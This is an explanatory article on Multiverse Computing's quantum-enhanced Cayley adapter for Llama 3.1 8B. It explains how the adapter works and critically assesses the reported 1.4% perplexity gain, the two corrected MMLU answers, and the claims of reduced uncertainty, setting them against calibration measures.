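# Accuracy and Uncertainty Gains of Multiverse Computing's Quantum-Enhanced Llama 3.1 8B over Its Base Model

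## What did Multiverse Computing report in May 2026?

In May 2026 Multiverse Computing, a company in San Sebastián, Spain, reported that it had run a small part of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on a quantum computer rather than on ordinary computer chips. The model was Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. The company's researchers added the *Cayley adapter*, a component with 6,144 trained numbers, to the model, which has about 8 billion. They reported that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell by 1.4% on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and that the model correctly answered two science questions it had previously got wrong.

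The researchers posted their paper on 7 May, and Multiverse Computing published its own account, *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026), on 11 May. News coverage followed, including Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*, which features an interview with the paper's first author, Borja Aizpurua. Live Science presented the work as a way to "reduce uncertainty" in AI systems and wrote that the new model could answer "several questions" the original could not. The company gives two such questions on its own page and refers to perplexity, not uncertainty. These differences determine what the experiment can be evidence for, and explaining them requires some terms from quantum computing and AI.

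### Language models and adapters

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's *parameters*, or weights. Training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions over a large body of text. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, most of them in a stack of 32 *layers*. The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer transforms in turn.

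Retraining all of those parameters takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to *freeze* them, which means leaving them unchanged, and train only a small set of new parameters added to the model, called an *adapter*. Multiverse's team put one adapter into one layer and compared the *base model*, Llama as Meta released it, with the *adapted model*, which has the same weights plus the adapter.

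A *benchmark* is a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule. The headline results involve two benchmarks, WikiText and MMLU. WikiText is the set of Wikipedia articles on which the team computed perplexity, where lower is better. MMLU, the source of the two science questions, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. It is usually scored by the share of questions a model gets right.

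### Qubits, circuits and shots

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A *qubit* also gives 0 or 1 when measured, but until then its state consists of two numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes are the probabilities of the two outcomes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and every further qubit doubles the count. A *gate* is a physical operation that changes the amplitudes. A *circuit* is a sequence of gates, usually ending in a measurement.

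Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A *measurement* yields a single outcome, such as 10, and destroys the state, so the machine runs the same circuit many times while the software counts how often each outcome occurs. Each run is a *shot*. Multiverse's team used 8,192 shots per circuit, which gives a typical error of about half a percentage point for an outcome whose true probability is one half. Hardware adds further errors because gates are slightly inaccurate and outside disturbances reach the chip. Live Science mentions disturbances from nearby qubits, the Earth's magnetic field and radiation from phones.

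An ordinary computer can *simulate* a circuit, which means calculating what it would do without using any qubits. The computer multiplies the amplitudes by the matrix that describes the gates. For two qubits, multiplying a 4×4 matrix by four amplitudes takes sixteen multiplications, and the result is exact. The programmer can also add artificial errors to imitate a real chip. Simulation becomes hard only as the number of qubits grows. A general state of 74 qubits has 2<sup>74</sup> amplitudes, or roughly 19 billion trillion.

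Every circuit in the Llama experiment has two qubits. The quantum processor, an IBM Heron r2 chip named ibm_basquecountry, has 156, so the team could run up to 64 separate pairs in parallel. Nearly every account of the work mentions the 156 qubits, but that number is a guide to throughput and gives little indication of how large or difficult any one quantum computation was.

### Three results that coverage runs together

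Perplexity is calculated over a whole test set, so measuring the drop on the quantum processor would have required running circuits for every token in the set, which the paper's methods section describes as impractical. The paper labels the adapted model's figure noiseless, meaning that it includes no hardware errors. Yet Multiverse Computing wrote on its page that perplexity improved "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU" (the quantum processing unit, or chip), which is inconsistent with the methods section. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Circuits Boost AI Language Skills by 1.4 Per Cent* makes a similar claim, that the improvement appears "when run on" the IBM machine. Readers who saw only the company's page or the news reports could not have noticed the inconsistency.

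The two corrected answers, one about planetary rings and one about gene flow, show that the adapter can improve individual answers, but not that it made the model more accurate overall, since it may have made other answers wrong. Live Science refers to "several" corrected answers but describes only two Llama questions. The paper does list more corrected answers, but they are mostly simple arithmetic and came from SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model the team used for experiments that would have taken too many resources to run on Llama.

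In the hardware run, the adapted model generated text token by token while the quantum processor carried out the adapter's share of the computation. A session for one Llama answer could last more than four hours. This part of the work required a quantum computer by definition. It was an engineering result, showing that the circuits ran and that their measurements were accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. An ordinary computer doing the same sixteen multiplications would have produced the same numbers without the errors.

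None of the three involves training on a quantum computer. The team trained the adapter entirely on classical machines, then loaded the resulting numbers into the circuits. Live Science explained this correctly in its article, but its headline said the opposite. *Ce que donne une IA sur puce quantique est spectaculaire* (2026), a French report on Techno-Science.net, mentions "partial training" on a quantum computer in its opening line but describes classical training a few paragraphs later. The company's page initially says that a quantum component "replaced" a portion of Llama, but later explains that the team added the component without removing anything.

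Describing lower perplexity as lower "uncertainty" is defensible, because perplexity falls when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. But most people would take "less uncertain" to mean that the model is better *calibrated*, so that its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. A model can improve on perplexity and stay just as overconfident as before, and neither the WikiText figure nor two corrected answers are enough to show whether calibration changed.

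### The authors and the company

Aizpurua, Singh, Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and Orús wrote the paper. Multiverse lists all five under its own research department, though some also hold academic posts. Aizpurua wrote the software, and Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse and its chief scientific officer, supervised the work. IBM provided access to the machine through its research network. The experiment was Multiverse's, though ForkLog's headline, *IBM Enhances AI Model with Quantum Processor*, credited IBM.

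Multiverse's main product, CompactifAI, compresses AI models using ordinary computers, not quantum hardware. It uses tensor networks, a mathematical technique from quantum physics, so the company calls it "quantum inspired". According to Walt (2025), in *From WhatsApp friends to a $500 million–plus valuation*, the founders met in a chat group about quantum computing in finance and later turned to shrinking other companies' open models until they run on cheap processors. The company's customers include Bosch, Moody's and the Bank of Canada. Walt also spoke to an outside specialist who doubted that the compressed models perform as well as the company says.

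*Multiverse Computing targets a $570m Series C at a $1.7bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was seeking up to $570 million from investors at a valuation of about $1.7 billion. In September 2026 the company released a coding model whose training data came partly from a hybrid quantum language model run on an IBM machine of the same type, according to its announcement, *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that quantum circuits improve language models. The paper declares no competing interests.

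The company also evaluated its own model. Its researchers chose the layer, trained the adapter, ran the tests and picked the examples. This is normal for a first paper. The benchmarks and scoring software are public, so anyone can recompute the base model's perplexity, but checking the adapted model is harder because the researchers offer their code only on request.

### The authors' own framing

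The authors' main claim, in a passage quoted by Live Science, is that their results are, to their knowledge, the first "end-to-end quantum enhancement" of a widely deployed language model on real superconducting hardware. They consider the results significant because the improvements "exist at all", not because of their size, which they expect to grow as quantum chips get larger and more reliable. But they also report that exact versions of circuits beyond two qubits already need more gates than current hardware can carry out before errors overwhelm the result.

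Multiverse Computing calls the work a "hardware-feasibility milestone" and writes, "We do not claim a quantum computational advantage." Quantum advantage means doing something on a quantum computer that no classical computer can do, and the company acknowledges that its two-qubit circuits are easy to simulate. IBM (2026) and the software firm Qedma did claim an advantage in July 2026, citing simulations of materials with up to 74 qubits on which several leading classical methods had failed to give consistent answers.

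Aizpurua spoke less carefully to Live Science, saying "you add something quantum and suddenly it answers correctly". This is a fair description of the order of events, but it doesn't establish that the quantum component caused the improvement. The team also added several thousand parameters trained on a large body of text, and those might have the same effect on any hardware.

The company's page also places Llama among "today's flagship AI models", which is generous. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* gives the model an index score of 111, more than fifty points below the best, and ranks it 197th out of 237. It ranked 30th of 67 when it came out. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scores 27%, while the best model scores 96%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real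 work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. Llama 3.1 8B is still respectable among small open models of its type, scoring 7 against a median of 6 in Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B*. The paper's term, "production-scale", is more accurate, because people do use models of this size in real products. But a method that helps a small model from 2024 may do nothing for a much stronger one, and the experiment did not test that.

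Multiverse explains the importance of its result by comparing it to a 2001 experiment. Lieven Vandersypen and colleagues used nuclear magnetic resonance, which manipulates the spins of atomic nuclei in a molecule, to factor 15 into 3 and 5. The arithmetic was trivial, but the experiment mattered because it was the first time Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring, had been run on a physical device. Multiverse sees its adapter similarly, as a small demonstration that something larger is physically possible.

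The parallel holds for the engineering but is weak on the theory. In 2001 physicists already had strong reason to want a bigger quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm would let it factor large numbers far faster than any known classical method. There is no comparable result for quantum adapters. The paper's scaling argument only compares how many parameters two quantum circuit designs need, so it gives no reason to expect either design to outperform a classical adapter.

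Some of the same researchers were more cautious six months later. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced whole layers of a 30-billion-parameter model with quantum modules. They again claimed no advantage, and found that a classical network of the same size performed a few percent better in nearly every comparison. They note that larger circuits would be beyond exact simulation, but "whether a useful window exists there remains unclear". Large circuits tend to be hard to train, and the restrictions that make them trainable may also make them easy to simulate.

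## How does the quantum adapter change the model's computation?

The adapter changes the input to one weight matrix. Each of Llama's layers has an *attention* step, in which tokens exchange information. Three matrices prepare for this exchange using the 4,096 numbers that represent each token. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, and the *value projection* produces the content that passes between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value projection is a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, so it turns each token's 4,096 numbers into 1,024. Multiverse put the adapter directly before the value projection in the seventh attention layer.

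The query and key matrices of that layer still receive the original numbers, so each token draws on the others there as much as before, and only the content it draws changes. Later layers then receive slightly different inputs, which changes the model's final probabilities.

### From 4,096 numbers to pairs of qubits

In the base model, the value projection W turns 4,096 incoming numbers, x, into y = Wx. In the adapted model, software first splits x into 1,024 consecutive groups of four. Each group has its own 4×4 rotation matrix, or *block*, and numbers in different groups do not mix until they reach W.

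The four amplitudes of a pair of qubits can hold one group of the model's numbers. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the software divides all four numbers by the group's length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and stores that length. A short quantum circuit then loads the results as the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11, a method called *amplitude encoding*. Further gates carry out the rotation, and then the machine measures both qubits.

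After 8,192 shots, the share that gave 10, for example, estimates the square of the third rotated amplitude. The software takes the square root, multiplies it by the stored length and attaches a sign. It does this for every group, joins the groups back into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list to W.

The amplitudes hold the data for the current token, which are different each time. The trained parameters set the gates, which stay the same for every token. Live Science quotes Aizpurua as saying that the first step is to "encode [the parameters]", but the publication added the bracketed words, which should refer to the token's data.

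Twelve qubits could hold all 4,096 numbers at once as amplitudes, since 2<sup>12</sup> is 4,096, but loading them is difficult. Amoussou and colleagues explain that preparing an arbitrary list of amplitudes takes a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the list, far deeper than current chips can run reliably. They also consider writing each number into the angle of a gate, which keeps the circuit short but needs far too many qubits for a model this wide. Splitting the numbers into groups of four avoids both problems but requires many small circuits, run as 16 batches of 64 qubit pairs for every token.

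### The Cayley formula

A quantum gate cannot lengthen or shorten a list of amplitudes, because the probabilities must still add up to 1 afterwards. Among matrices of ordinary real numbers, only rotations and reflections have this property, and mathematicians call them *orthogonal*. Standard training adjusts every entry of a matrix separately and would soon break it. The Cayley transform, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Arthur Cayley, solves this by training a different matrix, K, and calculating the rotation Q from it:

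Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and the exponent −1 means the inverse. K must be *skew-symmetric*, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal:

```
      [  0    a    b    c ]
K  =  [ -a    0    d    e ]
      [ -b   -d    0    f ]
      [ -c   -e   -f    0 ]
```

The diagonal entries are their own mirror images, so they must be zero. The six entries above the diagonal determine the six below it. Each block therefore has six trainable parameters, and the 1,024 blocks have 6,144 in total. Unconstrained 4×4 matrices would have 16 each, or 16,384 in total. The value projection has about 4.2 million weights.

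*Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, a 2025 paper on a related method, gives a short proof that the transform always produces an orthogonal matrix. Mirroring Q across its diagonal, written Qᵀ, turns K into −K, so

QᵀQ = (I − K/2)⁻¹(I + K/2)(I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹

Swapping the two middle factors doesn't change the product, because both orders give I − K²/4. After the swap, each factor is next to its own inverse, so the whole product reduces to I. The squared length of Qx is therefore xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx, the squared length of x. The length stays the same whatever values the six parameters take, so the software can reuse the length it stored before the rotation.

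If K is zero, Q is the identity and the adapter does nothing. *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from an overlapping team, starts its adapters at K = 0 so that the modified layer initially matches the original exactly. The trained Llama adapter is still fairly close to the identity. When the team broke the adapter down into simpler components, the largest was essentially the identity, with a coefficient of about 0.95, compared with 1 for an untrained adapter. That corresponds to typical rotations of roughly 18 degrees.

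The same construction already existed for ordinary hardware as *orthogonal finetuning*. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used blocks of Cayley rotations to adapt image generators. For 4,096 inputs and 1,024 blocks, its parameter formula also gives 6,144. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the rotation to a layer's input instead of its weights, as Multiverse's adapter does, and used it on language models. Multiverse's version differs mainly in what happens after the rotation.

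### The missing signs

Measurement gives the squares of the amplitudes, and −0.3 and +0.3 have the same square. The hardware can therefore recover the size of each rotated number, |Qx|, but not whether it is positive or negative. The weights in W depend on that difference. Multiverse's solution is to reuse the signs of the numbers that went in:

y = W(|Qx| · sgn(x))

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The result is correct unless the rotation changes a number's sign, in which case the adapter returns the right magnitude with the wrong sign.

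A smaller case with two numbers and one qubit shows how this happens. K has a single free entry, and setting it to 0.2 makes Q a rotation of about 11 degrees, with rows (0.980, −0.198) and (0.198, 0.980). Suppose the input is (0.5, 4), which has a length of 4.031.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.5 | 4 |
| True rotation Qx | −0.302 | 4.020 |
| Expected shots out of 8,192 | 46 | 8,146 |
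| Adapter's output | +0.302 | 4.020 |

The first number should have become negative, but the adapter returns it as positive because the input was positive. Its size is also less certain than the second number's. Chance would typically change the count of 46 by about 7 in either direction, giving an output between 0.28 and 0.32. The chip also misreads a qubit about 0.7% of the time. Without correction, that would wrongly add about 55 of the other 8,146 shots to the count of 46, more than doubling it and raising the output to about 0.45. Both kinds of error most affect small numbers that share a group with a large one.

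Copying signs also makes the output jump when an input changes sign. With the same Q, an input of (0.001, 4) produces a first output of +0.791, while (−0.001, 4) produces −0.793. A true rotation would give about −0.79 both times.

Qiu and colleagues point out that a plain rotation adds no computation when the model runs, because it can be multiplied into the weight matrix after training to give a new matrix of the same size. A rotation followed by copied signs can't be merged this way, because no single matrix can reproduce the jump that copying the signs creates. The adapted model is therefore not equivalent to Llama with slightly different value weights. But the extra step involves only an absolute value and a sign, which an ordinary processor can also compute easily.

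### How much the signs matter

The team tested the sign step on a compressed version of SmolLM2, with adapters in nine layers. Without the adapters, this model had a WikiText perplexity of 35.31.

| Treatment of signs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 35.31 |
| All outputs made positive | 42.47 |
| All outputs positive, with sizes estimated from simulated shots | 41.49 |
| Input signs copied | 35.05 |
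| Input signs copied, with 8,192 simulated shots | 35.10 |
| Full adapter, trained with copied signs | 34.86 |

Dropping the signs made perplexity 20% worse, far more than any gain the adapter could offer. Copying the signs brought perplexity slightly below its starting value. The result also depended on the number of shots. Perplexity was 35.83 with 1,024 shots, worse than the 35.31 without the adapter, and fell below 35.31 with 2,048 simulated shots.

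None of the table's rows uses the true signs, but a separate simulation compared true signs with copied ones. With 4×4 blocks in front of all 210 of SmolLM2's projection matrices, the model reached 34.73 with true signs and 34.68 with copied ones. Copying does worse in much larger blocks, but it appears to do no harm at this size. One likely reason is that small rotations rarely change a number's sign. Training can also adjust to the copied signs, since they are part of the formula it optimises.

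Other researchers have measured the signs instead of copying them. *Quantum Neural Networks for a Supply Chain Logistics Application* (2022) describes a simple way to compare the signs of neighbouring numbers by adding a gate that mixes the two, so that one outcome reflects their sum and the other their difference. The signs match if the sum outcome occurs more often. In the two-number example, a second set of 8,192 shots would give about 3,484 for the sum and 4,708 for the difference. That gap is many times larger than chance variation, so it would show that the signs are opposite.

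This comparison gives the same result for (−0.302, 4.020) and (0.302, −4.020), because reversing the sign of every amplitude leaves all the measured probabilities unchanged. *Quantum SEDONet* (2026), which applies quantum circuits to physics equations, recovers the true signs by making the output interfere with a known reference state. *Quantum Methods for Neural Networks and Application to Medical Image Classification* (2022) used a version of this idea on real hardware, with an extra qubit and a second loading step. Both additions make circuits longer and more prone to error, which is a reasonable argument for Multiverse's shortcut on today's chips.

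In the November follow-up, Amoussou and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring signed averages, which can fall anywhere between −1 and +1, instead of reconstructing amplitudes. A small trained layer then converts those averages into numbers the model can use.

### Training the adapter

With Llama's own weights frozen, training changed only the six numbers in each K. The team minimised a weighted sum of two penalties:

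L = 0.1 × L<sub>KD</sub> + 2.0 × L<sub>CE</sub>

L<sub>CE</sub> is the *cross-entropy*. For each token in the training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is small for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones. Perplexity is calculated from the same quantity, so training directly targeted the kind of improvement that the headline figure measures, though on different text.

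The KD in L<sub>KD</sub> stands for *knowledge distillation*, in which one model is trained to imitate another, called the teacher. This penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero when they agree. Before comparing them, the team flattened both sets of probabilities somewhat, so that unlikely tokens counted for more.

The teacher for the compressed SmolLM2 was the uncompressed original, which was a better model. The Llama in the experiment was never compressed, and the methods section names no teacher for it. If the teacher was the base model, distillation could only have kept the adapted model close to the base model, and any improvement must have come from the cross-entropy term. Whichever model was the teacher, the cross-entropy term has twenty times the weight of the distillation term.

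Training the Llama adapter took one pass through about 2 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia and instruction data, in about 3,800 updates of roughly 128 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. That is more than 300,000 tokens for every adapter parameter, so the adapter had almost no room to memorise text. Anything it learned must be a broad adjustment to how the model predicts.

### Choosing the layer

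The team ranked possible locations for the adapter before training. For SmolLM2, it scored all 210 projection matrices on how well each suited a rotation in small blocks, how strongly the loss responded to a first small change, and how much of the signal the rotation could capture. It lowered the scores of matrices near the model's first or last layers. Value projections in layers 1 to 16 ranked near the top, along with two kinds of matrix from the part of each layer that follows attention.

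For Llama, the team examined about 10 to 15 candidate layers by removing parts of the model or randomising weights to see the effect. Adapters at several locations in the middle of the model worsened WikiText perplexity. The value projection of the seventh attention layer was one of the few locations where an adapter improved it. The team warns that a poorly chosen location can damage the model.

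An adapter that starts as the identity leaves the model's predictions unchanged until training adjusts it to lower the loss on the training text. At the locations where the adapter failed, this adjustment did not carry over to WikiText. Inserting a trained rotation therefore does not guarantee better predictions, and the 1.4% figure comes from one location where it worked.

The team also judged the locations by WikiText perplexity, the measure it used for the headline result. Amoussou and colleagues, who ranked layers on the WikiText-2 test set in their own study, acknowledge that this choice "can favour every replaced model over the unmodified one" on that set. To check, they evaluated their models on C4, a collection of web text, and repeated the ranking on separate data. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95.

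That is some evidence that WikiText does not pick out an unusual set of layers. But they ranked the layers of a different model by how much damage deleting each one caused, and the May paper's account of layer selection describes no comparable check. Part of the 1.4% may come from using the test itself to choose the best of a dozen or so locations. Testing the same adapter on text that was not used to make that choice would show how much.

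## How much did the model's uncertainty fall?

The model's uncertainty fell only slightly by the one measure that Multiverse's team reported. The adapter lowered Llama's perplexity on WikiText from 8.877 to 8.752, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next word rose from 11.27% to 11.43%. Perplexity here measures the model's uncertainty about which word comes next in a Wikipedia article. The team did not measure whether the adapted model is better at judging when its own answers are wrong.

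### Perplexity and WikiText

Suppose a model reads a text and gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four words each time. For N words with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, the formula is

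PPL = exp[−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N]

which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. The logarithm makes bad surprises expensive. If the third word had a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/8, the perplexity in this example would jump from 4 to 20.

Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) computed the figures in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* with the lm-evaluation-harness, a free program that runs standard tests in the same way on different models. Its WikiText task covers all 62 documents in the test set of the WikiText-2 collection, according to *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on shortening the token sequences that models process.

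The harness feeds the model each article and records the probability the model gives to each actual next token, without having it generate any text. Llama splits many words into several tokens, so a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 make a word with a probability of 0.2. The harness adds the logarithms of these probabilities and divides by the number of words, not tokens, so that models that split words differently can be compared.

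The choice of unit greatly affects the percentage drop in perplexity. PyTorch's *quantization aware training*, a post about a method for compressing Llama models, lists the same two models' scores in several units. Perplexity per word fell from 23.316 to 19.403, or 16.8%. Perplexity per byte, which is roughly per character, fell from 1.850 to 1.785, or 3.5%. Both drops are calculated from the same predictions. Multiverse's 1.4% is a per-word figure.

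### From 8.877 to 8.752

| Per word of WikiText | Base model | Adapted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.877 | 8.752 | −0.125 |
| Negative log-probability in nats | 2.183 | 2.169 | −0.014 |
| Negative log-probability in bits | 3.150 | 3.130 | −0.020 |
| Typical probability of the correct word | 11.27% | 11.43% | +0.16 points |

Nats and bits measure the same quantity, using natural and base-2 logarithms respectively. Bits also measure storage space, and a compression program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. An ideal program using the base model's predictions would need about 3,150 bits to store a thousand words. Using the adapter would save about 20 bits, or less than three bytes.

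"Typical" here means the geometric mean over the whole test set. The same average could come from a tiny gain on nearly every word, or from larger gains on some words and losses on others. The paper gives no breakdown by article or kind of word. It gives a second figure, 8.759, for a simulation with modelled hardware errors.

The paper reports a 1.43% improvement, but a fall of 0.125 from 8.877 is 1.41%. Dividing by the new value, 8.752, gives 1.43%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values would give only 1.42%. The paper's percentages for larger adapters and for a version with 192 adapters all match division by the base value, so this one looks like a slip. Both figures round to the headline 1.4%, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. The 1.43% is also the relative increase in the typical probability of the correct word.

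### The size of the change

Engineers often shrink models by *quantisation*, storing numbers with fewer bits, and they measure the damage with WikiText perplexity. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested the same Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that Multiverse used. Perplexity rose from 7.32 with 16-bit weights to between 7.40 and 7.43 with 5-bit weights, an increase of 1.1% to 1.5%, and by 3.3% to 5.7% with 4-bit weights. The adapter's gain is therefore about the size of the loss from 5-bit storage, which most users would not notice.

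Kurt scored the models with llama.cpp, a program that averages over tokens. This is one reason the unmodified model gets 7.32 in llama.cpp and 8.877 in the harness. A word has slightly more than one token on average, so Kurt's percentages would be slightly larger if calculated per word.

Scores for the same model differ between publications for other reasons too. *OATS* (2024), a paper on removing weights from models, notes that earlier work used a different normalisation from the harness and divided the text differently. *RSQ* (2025), a paper on quantisation, found that perplexity generally falls when a model is given more preceding text, while the gaps between methods stay about the same. Comparisons are therefore safest within one set-up, and Multiverse's team rightly used the same program to compare the base and adapted models.

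Two sources used the harness to test Llama 3.1 8B, though in its *pretrained* version, which Meta had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. One is PyTorch's *Quantized Inference* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used AI software library. The other is *TorchAO* (2025), by Or, Jain and colleagues, who built the library's compression tools.

| Change to the model | Before | After | Change in perplexity | Source |
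|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley adapter (Instruct version) | 8.877 | 8.752 | −1.4% | Aizpurua and colleagues |
| 8-bit weights | 7.332 | 7.345 | +0.2% | PyTorch |
| 8-bit weights and intermediate values | 7.332 | 7.454 | +1.7% | PyTorch |
| 4-bit weights | 7.33 | 8.25 | +12.6% | Or and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights and intermediate values | 7.332 | 8.446 | +15.2% | PyTorch |
| 1,000 steps of training on conversations | 7.33 | 9.164 | +25% | Or and colleagues |

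The last row combines figures from two experiments and is only approximate. It still suggests that brief ordinary training can change WikiText perplexity many times more than the adapter did, though here the change was an increase because the training text consisted of conversations. Test settings can also affect perplexity more than the adapter did. The PyTorch page lists the unmodified pretrained model at 7.3315 in one table and 7.713 in another, a difference of 5%.

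Both scores are well below 8.877. The pretrained model predicts Wikipedia text better than the Instruct version, presumably because learning to hold conversations shifted the model away from plain text. The adapter closes roughly a tenth of this gap, perhaps by partly reversing that shift, since 22% of the adapter's training text was English Wikipedia and most of the rest was web pages.

WikiText's test articles also come from Wikipedia, and the paper does not mention removing them from the training data. The adapter is too small to have memorised them, but training on similar text could easily help more on this test than on others.

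### Better predictions and better answers

The link between perplexity and erratic output is much looser than Live Science suggests when it says that a model with high perplexity is "mathematically more likely to produce erratic outputs". For example, the Instruct version of Llama has worse WikiText perplexity than the pretrained version but answers more exam questions correctly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured MMLU accuracy of 69.1% for the Instruct version in its normal chat format and 62.8% for the pretrained version.

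Perplexity is also only loosely related to accuracy in compressed models. Three of Kurt's 5-bit versions had the same perplexity, 7.43, but their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 75.7% to 79.1%. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Ranking them by WikiText perplexity gave the right order for classification but the wrong order for questions involving numbers.

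One reason is that perplexity is an average over many tokens, while an answer can depend on a single one. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, copying a string of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of Llama's general type can copy ever longer stretches of one string with near certainty, it must copy some other strings wrongly while its perplexity on them stays almost perfect. They illustrated this with Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a long run of zeros and the same run with a 1 at the end.

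### Perplexity and overconfidence

Perplexity also combines two things that matter separately to a user, namely how often the model is right and how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues separate them for a simple test with two choices, in which the model always has the same confidence. If a is the share of correct answers and c is the confidence, then

ln PPL = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always 70% confident has a perplexity of 2.00. If further training makes it right 75% of the time and always 90% confident, its perplexity falls to 1.92. That is a 4% improvement, almost three times the adapter's, but the model's overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 15.

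A less accurate model can also have a lower perplexity if it is less confident. A model that is right 80% of the time and 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.53, compared with 1.75 for one that is right 75% of the time and 75% confident. The first model scores worse because the logarithm heavily penalizes the fifth of its answers that are confidently wrong. So a drop in perplexity could come from more correct predictions, more realistic confidence or both, and the 8.752 figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

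*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes perplexity as also a widely used indicator of uncertainty when models write free text. Researchers calculate the perplexity of the model's own answer, and a high value suggests that the model was unsure of it. Multiverse's figure is instead for articles that people wrote. The paper adds that even for a model's own answers, perplexity can't be compared directly with a probability of being correct.

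### Calibration and its measures

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines calibration as the agreement between a model's confidence scores and how often it is correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The scores can come from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or from asking it how sure it is.

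Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use two standard measures, and lower is better for both. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

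Here is an example with ten answers, six of them correct:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is half of 0.30 plus half of 0, or 0.15. The Brier score is 2.85 divided by 10, or 0.285. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%, its ECE would have been a perfect 0 and its Brier score 0.24, but its confidence would not have helped tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization* also points out this weakness of ECE. A model that gave 100% to its six correct answers and 0% to the other four would score 0 on both measures.

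Aizpurua and colleagues report neither measure, and they give no confidence scores for the two science questions. They do report how often the models chose the right answer when asked each question repeatedly, which gives some indication of how stable the answers are but doesn't measure calibration.

The base model certainly has room to improve. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated both measures on MMLU from the probabilities of all four answer options:

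| Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Instruct, without chat format | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| Instruct, with chat format | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |

Instruction tuning made the model more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers also showed the Instruct version a question with a possible answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Depending on how they asked, its confidence was 8 to 24 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as its own than when the same answer came from the user. A test on Wikipedia articles could not detect this kind of overconfidence, because such a test has no answers to judge.

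The effect of instruction tuning on calibration depends on the task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests by purpose. On this task, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.329, better than the pretrained version's 0.396, though both were poor. Across eight such pairs, instruction tuning worsened calibration in five and improved it in three. A fair picture of the adapted model's calibration would therefore require scores from several tasks.

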